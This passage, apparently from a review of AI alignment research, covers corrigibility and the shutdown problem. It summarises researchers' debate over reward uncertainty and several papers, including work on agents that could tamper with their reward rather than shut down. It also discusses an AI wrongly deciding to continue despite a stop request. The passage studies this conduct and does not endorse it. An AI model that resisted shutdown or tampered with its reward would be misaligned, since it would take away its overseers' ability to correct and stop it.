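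Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, commented that Yudkowsky's argument had a narrower purpose. Many researchers expect it to be very difficult to write a procedure that would learn the right values from unlimited data, and they hope that a corrigible AI would make one unnecessary. The argument shows that uncertainty about rewards doesn't remove the need for such a procedure, because an AI that has learned all it can is only as good as its learning procedure. Vendrov largely agreed, and thought their remaining difference was mostly about how best to explain the problem.

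Christiano still saw some grounds for optimism, since that limit may be a long way off. He understood Russell to believe that cognitive science could keep pace with AI, so that researchers would always have a good enough model of human values for the AI systems of the time. Christiano found this mostly plausible as a temporary measure, or if AI did much of the cognitive science. Vendrov thought even a temporary solution could be very valuable, particularly if it gave researchers time to use AI in alignment research.

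*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an AI with imperfect values wouldn't necessarily ignore a request to stop, because an agent that cares about human preferences would treat the request as a credible signal of them. An AI could often fail to do what people want and still care enough about an emphatic warning to stop before causing an existential catastrophe. This is a reasonable objection to treating every error in an AI's values as fatal. But it doesn't help if the AI has already taken the request into account and wrongly concluded that people would be better off if it continued.

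Other researchers try to build in corrigibility separately. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers environments where an agent can shut down, for a reward of zero, or tamper with its reward so that it stays at more than twice its normal maximum. It shows that no single reward function can satisfy five standard criteria for corrigibility in all such environments. It therefore proposes several objectives in strict order of priority, so that an agent considers its task only after meeting its safety requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. Unlike in the off-switch game, the agent does not need to be trying to maximise what a human wants.
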